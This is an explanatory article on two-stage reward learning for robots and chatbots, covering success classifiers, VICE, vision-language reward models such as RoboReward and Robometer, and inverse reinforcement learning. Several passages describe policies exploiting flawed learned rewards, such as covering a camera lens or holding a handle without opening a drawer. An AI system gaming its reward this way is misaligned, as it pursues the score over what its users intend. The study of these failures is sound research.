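# Learning a reward function first and optimising a policy second: costs, inefficiency and inherited errors

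## The two stages and the data they start from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a language model, learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a numerical score. Textbook problems take the reward function as given, but for most tasks that people care about, nobody has written one, so engineers often learn it from data. They collect examples of what they want, fit a reward function to the examples, and then train the agent to maximise the fitted function. Developers train some robots to handle objects this way. They also use it to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The extra stage adds work, and the agent pursues whatever the fitted function rewards, even where that function is wrong.

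### A robot and a drawer

Suppose a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet. The state $s$ consists of the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the gripper and how far each drawer is open at one moment. An action $a$ is one command to the motors. The state that follows an action depends partly on chance, since the gripper may slip off the handle. The policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines the field's standard model, the Markov decision process, by five elements: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. Given these five elements, the agent has to find the policy.

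The reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to each step. In a simulator it could be 1 at the step when the middle drawer first stands 20 centimetres out, at which point the attempt ends, and 0 at every other step. What the agent maximises is the return, the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$:

$$R(\xi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards worth less than early ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an attempt that opens the drawer at step 50 has a return of about 0.61, and one that opens it at step 100 has a return of about 0.37. Faster attempts therefore have higher returns, although the reward function contains no term for speed. Because chance affects every attempt, the measure of a policy is its expected return, the average return over the trajectories it produces.

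A value function gives the expected return from a state onward. Suppose the gripper has closed round the handle and the drawer will be open in ten more steps. The reward at that moment is 0, but the value is about 0.90. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values because a single reward at the end of a long attempt gives little guidance about which earlier commands helped, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

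### Why people learn rewards instead of writing them

In the simulator, the drawer reward is a line of code that reads the drawer's position. That line doesn't work in a kitchen, where the robot has a camera but no variable that holds the position. It also leaves out most of what the owner cares about, such as the handle staying on and the glasses on top of the cabinet not falling. A programmer could add a term for each, but would then have to choose the weights. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) notes that such preferences and trade-offs are hard to encode by hand and that small errors can lead to unsafe behaviour. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) argues that writing rewards is also specialist work, which excludes users who can't define them mathematically.

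Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that games come with a score, while tasks such as answering email or running a business do not, and that the user often understands the objective only implicitly. Ready-made scores are poor substitutes. They list BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality, among the proxies that produce degenerate solutions when a system optimises them directly.

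Leike and colleagues base their case for learning the reward on two explicit assumptions. The first is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Anyone can see whether the drawer is open, for example, but hardly anyone could write out the motor commands to open it. The second is that machine learning can capture the user's intentions accurately enough. This assumption is riskier, because the accuracy needed depends on how hard the agent then optimises. Leike and colleagues observe that a more capable agent may be more likely to produce surprising, unintended behaviour, though it may also be better at avoiding unsafe states.

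### The pipeline as two optimisation problems

Write $D$ for the data, $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of reward functions under consideration (say, everything a certain neural network can represent) and $\mathcal{L}$ for a loss that measures how badly a reward function accounts for the data. Reward fitting solves

$$\hat{R} = \arg\min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(R; D)$$

and policy training then solves

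$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat{R}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Leike and colleagues describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?".

Neither line contains the true reward, the function that scores behaviour as the user intends. The data appear only in the first line, so they affect the policy only through $\hat{R}$, and nothing in policy training separates the correct parts of $\hat{R}$ from the incorrect ones. The expectation is taken over trajectories that the policy produces, which may not resemble the situations in $D$ and can move further from them as training changes the policy.

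Fitting a reward to labelled photographs or judged video clips is ordinary supervised learning, whereas training the policy requires the robot to act, in the world or in simulation, often over a very large number of attempts. The two stages are less separate when the data are demonstrations, because many methods must solve a policy optimisation problem each time they evaluate a candidate reward.

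### What the data look like

A success example is an observation of the world with the task done, without the actions that led there. For the drawer, it would be a photograph of the cabinet with the middle drawer open, and a data set might hold a hundred of these, taken in different light. Eysenbach and colleagues stress that such examples are easy to collect. A person can open the drawer with two hands even though the robot has one arm, or search the internet for pictures of a task they could not perform themselves. However, the photographs don't show how to reach the handle or in what order to move.

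A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions. Someone guides the arm by hand through the reach, the grasp and the pull while software logs every step. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) then searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Demonstrations give detailed information, but only about the states they cover. A set of clean pulls, for example, includes no state in which the gripper has slipped. Baur and colleagues list this sparse coverage as the main limit of such data. The demonstrator must also know how to do the task, so the human has to solve the credit assignment problem. Leike and colleagues expect that following such behaviour will not usually take an agent far beyond human performance.

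For a comparison, the robot makes the attempts and the person only judges them. For example, the gripper might reach the middle handle and slip in one clip, and open the top drawer in the other. The person picks the better clip, and preference-based reward learning fits a reward function under which the preferred clips tend to score higher. The person needs no skill with the robot, and the clips can show the agent's own clumsy behaviour, which demonstrations would never include. But each judgement provides at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show how to trade off anything that was the same in both clips.

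### Choices that reveal a reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to treat such different data as one kind of evidence. They model the person as choosing an option $c^*$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, which may be explicit or merely implied. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into a robot trajectory, or a distribution over trajectories, so that a reward function $r$ can score it. The person chooses well but imperfectly:

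$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\!\big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring clip in this model. If a candidate reward function scores one clip at 2 and another at 1, the formula predicts that the person picks the higher-scoring clip about 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 5$. At $\beta = 0$, both clips are equally likely to be picked. Fitting a reward means finding a function that assigns high probability to the choices people made, and the negative logarithm of this probability can serve as the loss $\mathcal{L}$.

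A comparison fits the formula directly, because the options are the two clips and each clip stands for itself. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown, and the person implicitly picks one. The formula also covers behaviour that nobody intended as teaching. If the owner presses the off switch as the arm swings towards the glasses, the options are to press or to do nothing, and pressing stands for the trajectory in which the arm stops where it is.

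Jeon and colleagues do not include success examples in their list of feedback types. The nearest type they list is the state in which a robot finds a room. A pristine carpet suggests that people have been walking around it, so they treat the state as a choice among possible states and ground it in the human trajectories that end there. A photograph of an open drawer can be treated the same way, as the person's choice of this state out of all the states the cabinet could be in. The fit is looser, because a drawer that someone levered out with a crowbar may look much like one that someone pulled open, and the person who took the photograph was not endorsing either method.

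The formalism also lets us compare how much each kind of data narrows down the reward. In a small grid-world example from Jeon and colleagues, one demonstration ruled out more candidate rewards than one comparison did. A comparison between two paths that both reached the goal gave no information about whether reaching the goal mattered. In large amounts, however, comparisons are more informative. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that they leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations, because a demonstration constrains the reward only among trajectories with the same starting state, while a comparison can rank any two trajectories. These results are compatible, and they agree with what Jeon and colleagues found when they let an algorithm choose which feedback to request. Demonstrations were the best query early on, and comparisons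 were the best later, for fine-tuning.

All of this depends on having the right set of options. If the demonstrator steers the arm with a joystick that cannot rotate the wrist, a learner that assumes every trajectory was available will mistake the awkward sideways grasp for a preference. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model of the human can leave the robot with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. Baur and colleagues say the framework provides a common interpretation of feedback but does not by itself supply a scalable method for learning from several types at once.

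The idea of inferring a reward from behaviour is older than this formalism, and it underlies an early proposal in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems act as people intend. In an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, Paul Christiano describes the proposal as observing what the user says and does, inferring the user's preferences, and trying to make the world better according to them. He finds the approach promising but argues that it needs a model of human error. A perfectly accurate model of a person would only reproduce that person's behaviour, so a system that is to do better must know which of the person's actions were mistakes. The $\beta$ in the formula above models mistakes crudely, as random noise that becomes rarer as the reward lost by a mistake increases. Christiano considered the problem unsolved even for someone with unlimited computation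 and a complete table of what the person would do in every situation. A related line of work, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) continues, drops the separate inference stage and models assistance as a game in which the user and assistant share a reward function that the assistant is initially uncertain about.

### Frozen, alternating and absent rewards

Systems that learn a reward can differ greatly in when they learn it. In the simplest version, called a frozen reward, engineers fit $\hat{R}$ once and hold it fixed while the policy trains. Suppose the network that scores the robot's camera images gives a high score whenever the gripper covers part of the lens. A policy that discovers this will keep collecting the high score for the rest of training, because the procedure never updates $\hat{R}$.

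The alternative is to train the policy for a while, gather its new trajectories, refit the reward and repeat. Images with a covered lens now enter the data as failures, and their score falls. Leike and colleagues propose this kind of arrangement, training the reward model and the agent concurrently with the user in the loop. In imitation learning, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe an earlier algorithm that samples trajectories from the current policy and fits a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) that separates them from the expert's. It then takes one deliberately small policy step and repeats. Refitting repairs errors that a frozen reward would keep, but the policy must now optimise a reward that keeps changing, and if the corrections come from people, those people must stay available during training.

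Some methods learn no separate reward. Behavioural cloning trains a network to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. The method of Eysenbach and colleagues learns a value function directly from success examples and the robot's own experience. Some work on comparisons computes a policy that agrees with the judgements without recovering a reward. The distinction between these direct methods and alternation is not sharp. In adversarial imitation, a policy trains against a classifier that learns to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Ho and Ermon present this as a way of extracting a policy directly from data, while Eysenbach and colleagues describe the same family of methods as repeatedly learning a success classifier.

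### Two charges against the detour

Ho and Ermon wrote that learning a cost function and then extracting a policy from it "is indirect and can be slow", and asked why anyone should do so when the aim is usually just to act like the expert. They were criticising IRL with reinforcement learning in an inner loop, which clearly takes a lot of computation. Their criticism does not fully apply to learning from comparisons or success examples, which needs no inner loop. Eysenbach and colleagues raise a different objection there, that a separate reward model brings more hyperparameters to tune and more code to debug. Leike and colleagues argue, however, that a learned reward saves human effort, because once it exists the user need not give feedback on every one of the agent's interactions, of which there may be millions.

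The other criticism is that the policy inherits the reward's mistakes. Suppose the photographs of the open drawer mostly show a hand still on the handle. The fitted reward may then score contact with the handle nearly as highly as an open drawer, and contact is much easier to achieve. If policy training works as designed, the robot will learn to grasp the handle and stay there without opening the drawer.

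## Learning a reward from examples of success

What the learner compares the photographs with partly determines whether the robot learns to open the drawer or merely to hold its handle. A hundred pictures of an open drawer have a lot in common, including the cabinet, the kitchen and perhaps the hand, and the learner can tell which of these matter only by comparing them with other pictures. The usual method is to train a success classifier, a network that takes a state $s$ and outputs a number $D(s)$ between 0 and 1. Its positive training examples are the success examples, and its negatives are other states, such as frames from the robot's early attempts or photographs of the cabinet with every drawer shut. Policy training then uses the classifier's output as the reward.

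For one simulated drawer task, Eysenbach and colleagues generated each success example by setting the drawer to a random open position and placing the gripper on its handle. A classifier for that task needs negative examples in which the gripper touches the handle of a closed drawer. Without them, contact with the handle separates successes from failures as well as the drawer's position does.

### What the classifier computes

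Write $p(s \mid \text{success})$ for the density of state $s$ among the success examples and $q(s)$ for its density among the negatives. If the two sets carry equal weight, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s \mid \text{success})}\big[\log D(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[\log (1 - D(s))\big].$$

A flexible enough network can set $D(s)$ separately for each state, so it is enough to minimise $-p(s \mid \text{success}) \log D(s) - q(s) \log(1 - D(s))$ at each one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

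$$D^*(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{success})}{p(s \mid \text{success}) + q(s)}, \qquad \frac{D^*(s)}{1 - D^*(s)} = \frac{p(s \mid \text{success})}{q(s)}.$$

The odds for a state are its density among the success examples divided by its density among the negatives. Suppose that views of the drawer 20 centimetres out make up 20% of the success examples and 1% of the negatives. The odds for such a view are 20 to 1, the output is about 0.95 and the log-odds are about 3.0. Giving the negatives ten times the weight would divide all the odds by ten, which would lower every log-odds by 2.3 and leave the order of the states unchanged.

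Either the success probability $D(s)$ or its log-odds, $\log D(s) - \log(1 - D(s))$, can serve as the reward. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes using the probability, while Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, use the log-odds. The choice matters most when $D(s)$ is close to 1. Raising $D(s)$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the probability reward and 2.3 to the log-odds reward, so a policy that maximises log-odds gains far more from reaching states that look slightly more like the examples.

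### Why success examples do not fix the reward

A designer would want the reward to be $p(\text{success} \mid s)$, the probability that state $s$ solves the task. By Bayes' rule, as Eysenbach and colleagues set it out,

$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{success})\; p(\text{success})}{p(s)},$$

where $p(s)$ is how often the user visited $s$, on successful and unsuccessful occasions alike. The examples give an estimate of $p(s \mid \text{success})$, and $p(\text{success})$ is the same for every state. But the user handed over only the successes, so the data contain no information about $p(s)$.

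Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that puts objects away. The person who collects the examples usually uses a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly handles the shelves near the floor. To put numbers on this, suppose that 90% of the success examples show an object on the high shelf and 10% show one on the low shelf. What these examples imply about the two shelves depends on the visits that we assume:

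| Visits put in for $p(s)$ (high / low) | High shelf: examples ÷ visits | Low shelf: examples ÷ visits | Inferred odds, high to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| User visited both equally (50 / 50) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9 to 1 |
| User visited as the examples fall (90 / 10) | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Robot's own visits (10 / 90) | 9 | 0.11 | 81 to 1 |

More photographs wouldn't help, because even a million of them would only give a very precise estimate of the 90/10 split, and all three rows of the table would still fit it. A record of the user's failed attempts would help. So would yes-or-no labels on states that someone else had chosen, because such labels are direct evidence about $p(\text{success} \mid s)$.

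An ordinary success classifier produces the last row whenever its negatives come from the robot. Substituting Bayes' rule into the optimal odds gives

$$\frac{p(s \mid \text{success})}{q(s)} = \frac{p(\text{success} \mid s)}{p(\text{success})} \cdot \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

The second factor compares the user's visits with those in the negatives. If the user really did choose the high shelf nine times out of ten, both shelves are equally good, yet the classifier favours the high one by 81 to 1 because the robot rarely goes there. The robot then works at the shelf that is harder for it to reach. The factor disappears only if the user and the robot visit states equally often, an unstated assumption that Eysenbach and colleagues find in earlier methods. Fitting a density to the success examples and using that as the reward doesn't avoid the problem. It favours the high shelf by 9 to 1 however often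 the user visited each shelf, because it rewards states for being common in the user's experience.

The ambiguity is limited because a state that never solves the task never appears among correctly labelled success examples, so an ideal classifier gives it odds of zero under any assumption about visits. If a drawer is plainly either open or shut, the unknown visits can distort the ranking of different open positions but cannot make a shut drawer look open. The ambiguity does more damage when success is a matter of degree or when there are several routes to it. Eysenbach and colleagues report that their own direct method, recursive classification of examples, also assumes equal visits but still succeeded in experiments that violated this assumption.

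They offer a second approach, in which the policy maximises its success probability under whichever $p(s)$ makes that probability lowest. This worst-case $p(s)$ puts little weight on success examples that the policy already reaches often and more on those it rarely reaches, so a good policy has to reach many of them. Such a policy keeps working if some of the examples turn out to be mislabelled, but it is somewhat less efficient because it cannot simply head for the nearest success.

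### How a policy exploits a frozen classifier

The derivation above assumes that the classifier has training data for every region of states the policy visits. If neither the positive nor the negative examples include anything like $s$, both densities are close to zero and the data don't determine their ratio. The network still outputs a number, which depends on how it extrapolates. If that number is high, the policy is rewarded for reaching $s$ whether or not $s$ is a success, as with the covered camera lens described earlier.

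In Singh's example, a robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker. The policy learned to move the arm in a peculiar way that the negatives did not include, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still away from the marker. Singh concludes that the user must supply negatives that cover every part of the space the robot might visit. This is hardly possible for an arm with a camera, since the user would have to foresee every odd posture, shadow and obstruction before training started. Testing the classifier on held-out photographs wouldn't reveal the missing negatives if the photographs came from the same collection as the training data.

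### Using the policy's own states as negatives

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), the method of Fu and colleagues, uses the states the policy reaches as negatives, so the user supplies only examples of success. Training starts with a random classifier and a random policy, then alternates between them. With the classifier fixed, the policy trains to increase its reward. The classifier then trains to separate the robot's new states from the success examples, which lowers the score of any posture the policy was exploiting. According to Singh, this continues until the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's states from the examples. Adversarial imitation learning uses the same loop, but with full demonstrations instead of success examples.

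The repair has a side effect, because the robot's successes are also used as negatives. Suppose the two shelves are the only states, and the user's examples are split 90/10 between the high shelf and the low one. While the robot spends 10% of its time at the high shelf, the classifier's odds are 81 times higher for that shelf than for the low one, and the policy moves there. By the time the robot spends 99% of its time at the high shelf, the odds are about 0.9 for the high shelf and 10 for the low one, so they are now 11 times higher for the low shelf. The odds are equal only when the robot also divides its time 90/10. $D(s)$ is then 0.5 everywhere and the log-odds reward is zero. The loop therefore pulls the policy towards the proportions in the user's examples, which need not be the behaviour most likely to succeed. In practice the match is never exact, because, as Eysenbach and colleagues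 point out, the agent would have to spend every time step in success states, whereas a real attempt begins with the drawer shut.

The reward changes after every round, so value estimates from one round can be wrong in the next. If the classifier trains too fast, it separates the two sets completely and gives the policy little guidance about which failures were closer to success. If it trains too slowly, the policy has time to exploit it. Engineers can manage this balance in several ways, each of which needs tuning. The classifier-based methods that Eysenbach and colleagues ran as baselines differed in the weight of the penalty on steep classifier gradients (0 or 10), in how they treated the ends of episodes, and in the loss. Some used a loss that treats the robot's states as unlabelled instead of as failures, since some of those states may be successes.

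VICE also needs a lot of data. Fu and colleagues used between 500 and 10,000 success states, and Singh says it needs thousands of positive examples. The original algorithm trained on-policy, meaning that each update uses only fresh experience from the current policy, which takes a lot of time on a real robot. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), the paper behind Singh's article, addresses both problems with a version that reuses old experience and asks the user for labels during training. The algorithm picks an image from the robot's experience, guided by the classifier's probability estimates, and the user marks it as a success or a failure.

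A run produces tens or hundreds of thousands of transitions, but the user answers only tens of questions, so queries alone would use very little of the robot's data. Combining the answers with VICE's automatic negatives uses the rest. The combined method needed about 80 success images and 25 to 75 answers per task. A robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster in just over an hour, and to put a book into an empty slot on a shelf or drape a cloth over a box in less than four hours each. These requirements are modest, but every new task needs its own images, answers and robot time, because a classifier trained to recognise success at one task can't be used for another.

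### One reward model for many tasks

Robotics researchers now often replace the classifier for a single task with a general reward model, which scores how well a video fulfils a written instruction. They usually start from a vision-language model, which has been trained on large amounts of images and text. In their November 2026 survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues count 114 methods that build robot rewards on such pretrained models. Many of these methods score progress as well as success, which eases the credit assignment problem. The models score videos because a single image can be ambiguous when similar-looking states have different histories, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*.

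These models are usually frozen when used as rewards, so they don't get new negative examples from the policy as VICE does. Their developers have to include enough failures in the training data beforehand, which is difficult because public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) create examples of failure from videos of successful attempts. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A clip of a robot putting a pepper into a pot becomes a failure at "clean the pot on the stove" and a partial success at putting the pepper on the shelf. The other method cuts the video off before the task is finished. A vision-language model checks the resulting labels and discards doubtful ones. The researchers also add real successes and failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot evaluations in which people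 scored each attempt. The training set has 45,072 scored episodes, and the reward model outputs a grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion) for the whole episode.

Lee and colleagues chose grades after an experiment in simulation. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on a learned success-or-failure verdict did clearly worse. The researchers measure accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one. On 2,831 test episodes that people had checked, the larger of their two models, with 8 billion parameters, had an error of 0.665. The same network without their training had an error of 0.892, and GPT-5 mini, the best of the other models they tested, had 0.691.

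Much of this accuracy comes from the manufactured failures. When Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model without them, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On the RoboArena episodes, the error hardly changed (0.806 with manufactured failures and 0.797 without) because the training set already contained real failures of that kind. A reward model apparently needs failures from roughly the settings in which it will be used, and real failures on one type of robot do not replace failures on others.

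Lee and colleagues then used the model to improve a pretrained policy on a real robot arm, in two tasks that the training data did not include. They compared it with a person's verdict on each episode and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

| Reward used in policy training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
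|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person's verdict | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, the two-success gap between RoboReward and the person on the drawer task could easily be chance. The five-success gap on the monkey task is more suggestive. The large improvements over the starting policy are much harder to attribute to luck.

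*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses far more data, over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, together with human videos and simulations. Its main change is how it uses failed attempts. It labels progress in a successful demonstration by elapsed time, so the frame halfway through has a progress of 0.5. Elapsed time doesn't measure progress in a failed attempt, and labelling one by hand takes a lot of work. Robometer therefore also trains on pairs of videos, predicting which one better fulfils the instruction. Each pair compares a success with a failure at the same task, a correct video with one of a different task, or a demonstration with a copy that runs partly backwards to imitate progress being undone. The finished model outputs progress and a success prediction for every frame, and a preference when it receives two videos.

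Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested the ranking with Kendall's $\tau_a$, the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order. On robots and scenes outside the training data, Robometer scored 0.64 in the results table (0.66 in the text), against 0.50 and 0.47 for the two RoboReward models. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the correct order. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data instead of its own, so its larger dataset accounts for much of its lead.

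In policy training on a real robot, Robometer raised the success rate on a single-stage task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while the smaller RoboReward model reached 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at the starting 20%. The developers attribute the difference to RoboReward's tendency to give top grades when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended episodes early and reinforced the mistake. RoboReward was trained on tens of thousands of episodes but still had the same problem as the exploited classifier.

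Robometer's developers acknowledge that it may misjudge rare failures and cannot detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips. The survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots and found that the best final scores rank whole attempts well enough to select or filter them. Scores during an attempt tended to reflect how far the attempt had run more than the state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. The survey also questions the artificial failures, because running a video backwards teaches a model to score reversed motion lower, while real failures, such as dropping an object, happen in forward motion. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, also warn that progress scores can stay high after a wrong move.

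### Spreading the cost of the first stage

If a general reward model costs $F$ to build and $c$ to apply to each new task, the average cost over $n$ tasks is $F/n + c$ per task. For RoboReward, $F$ includes a labelling procedure that Lee and colleagues describe as deliberately expensive and too slow to run during policy training. They run it once, then train a compact model to reproduce its grades in a single pass. Applying that model to a new task takes a written instruction and some computation.

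The saving in human labour per task is modest. Lee and colleagues trained each policy for 6,000 steps, in episodes of at most 70 steps, so the person who supplied verdicts had to judge at least 86 episodes per task. The 2019 method with queries needed roughly 105 to 155 images and answers. A general reward model removes this labour, which adds up over hundreds of tasks, but the robot must still practise every task. In the Robometer experiments, a person still had to put the objects back after each attempt.

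Reusing a reward model also spreads its errors across tasks. RoboReward's error averages 0.665 but is 1.394 on recordings from one two-armed robot, and a team that adopted the model for a similar machine might not know this. One remedy is further training on local data. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues adapted Robometer to a separate collection of robot failures by training a small set of added weights, which takes a single graphics processor, and its ranking score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The underlying vision-language model, given the same further training but not Robometer's original training, reached only 0.07. However, the collection held about 11,000 trajectories, which is far more data than 80 photographs and a few dozen answers.

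## Learning a reward from demonstrations

A demonstration shows how someone did a task as well as the result. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell wanted to use it to help machines acquire an expert's skill and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Any reward that leads to the expert's behaviour is enough for the first use, but the second requires the reward the system is optimising, which is much harder to get from demonstrations.

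Both require a lot of computation. To test whether a candidate reward explains the demonstrations, most IRL algorithms train a policy on it, so they repeat policy optimisation, the pipeline's second stage, many times while learning the reward.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Take a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on the state, and let $a_1$ stand for whatever action the demonstrator takes in $s$. Write $V$ for the value function of the demonstrator's policy under $R$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's test of whether the demonstrator is acting optimally. For every state $s$ and every other action $a$,

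$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1)\, V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

The demonstrator's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The reward for being in $s$ doesn't affect this comparison, because the demonstrator receives it whichever action comes next.

A reward of 1 in every state passes this test for any behaviour, as does a reward of 0 in every state. With a reward of 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a task that never ends, every state is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so both sides equal 100 and no action beats any other. These rewards fit a demonstrator who opens the middle drawer, one who slams it and one who never moves. (If opening the drawer ends the attempt, a positive constant reward favours keeping it shut, because the reward then keeps accumulating.) Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy and treat it as a key issue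 for all three of their algorithms.

Excluding constant rewards still leaves a very large family. Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the state. Most of the added terms cancel along a trajectory. Their discounted sum after $h$ steps is $\gamma^h\Phi(s_h) - \Phi(s_0)$, and over an endless trajectory only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That amount depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

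For the drawer, let $\Phi$ be 1 while the gripper holds the handle and 0 otherwise. Shaping then adds 0.99 to the reward when the robot takes hold, subtracts 0.01 for each further step of holding, and subtracts 1 when it lets go. If the robot never lets go, the discounted penalties add up to exactly the initial bonus. The shaped reward looks quite different from one given only for an open drawer, but perfect demonstrations fit both equally well, so recording more of them doesn't help distinguish the two.

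More varied demonstrations can resolve some other ambiguities about the reward. For example, if the bottom drawer was stuck in every demonstration, nobody can tell whether the demonstrator would have preferred it. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh study a learner that works through a sequence of tasks and receives a new demonstration each time it acts suboptimally. In continuous control, *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Expert-Learner Zero-Sum Games* (Xue, Lian and colleagues, 2023) shows that cost weights different from the expert's can produce exactly the same control law.

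Demonstrations also don't reveal how the demonstrator plans. A driver who stays behind a slow lorry may dislike overtaking, or may not be looking far enough ahead to see the benefit. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out that many pairs of reward and planning process generate the same behaviour. Standard IRL resolves this ambiguity by assuming that people weigh all future steps. Kim, Jeong and colleagues compared this assumption with a model whose foresight is limited and varies from state to state, using data from 52 people in a simulated road-crossing task and 47 in a simulated highway task. On held-out episodes, the limited-foresight model predicted the person's action 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, against 54.9% for the standard model, and 71.8% of the time in the highway task,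 against 62.9%. The two models learned consistent rewards, so the better predictions seem to come mainly from how the limited-foresight model represents planning.

Imitating an expert often doesn't require resolving the ambiguity in the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) show in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This works when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation. A policy that matches the expert's average total of every feature then has the same expected return as the expert, whatever the weights are.

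### Choosing one reward by maximum entropy

An algorithm still has to settle on something. Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward that best separates the demonstrated policy from other, worse policies, which gives a linear program that computers solve efficiently. Maximum-entropy IRL, the basis of many later methods, starts from feature matching instead. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a list of features, such as how far each drawer has moved and how hard the gripper presses, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write the problem as

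$$\max_\pi \; H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's actions are. Many policies match the expert's feature totals, and the most random of them has no regularities beyond those needed to match the totals.

The reward comes in through the constraints. Each feature's constraint has a weight, and together the weights $\theta$ define a reward $R_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. The solution picks actions with probability

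$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) \propto \exp Q_\theta(s,a),$$

where $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking $a$ in $s$, including a bonus for later randomness. This is close to the noisy chooser in Jeon and colleagues' formula, applied one action at a time with $\beta = 1$. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for rewards of this linear form, the problem is equivalent to finding the $\theta$ under which the demonstrated actions are most probable.

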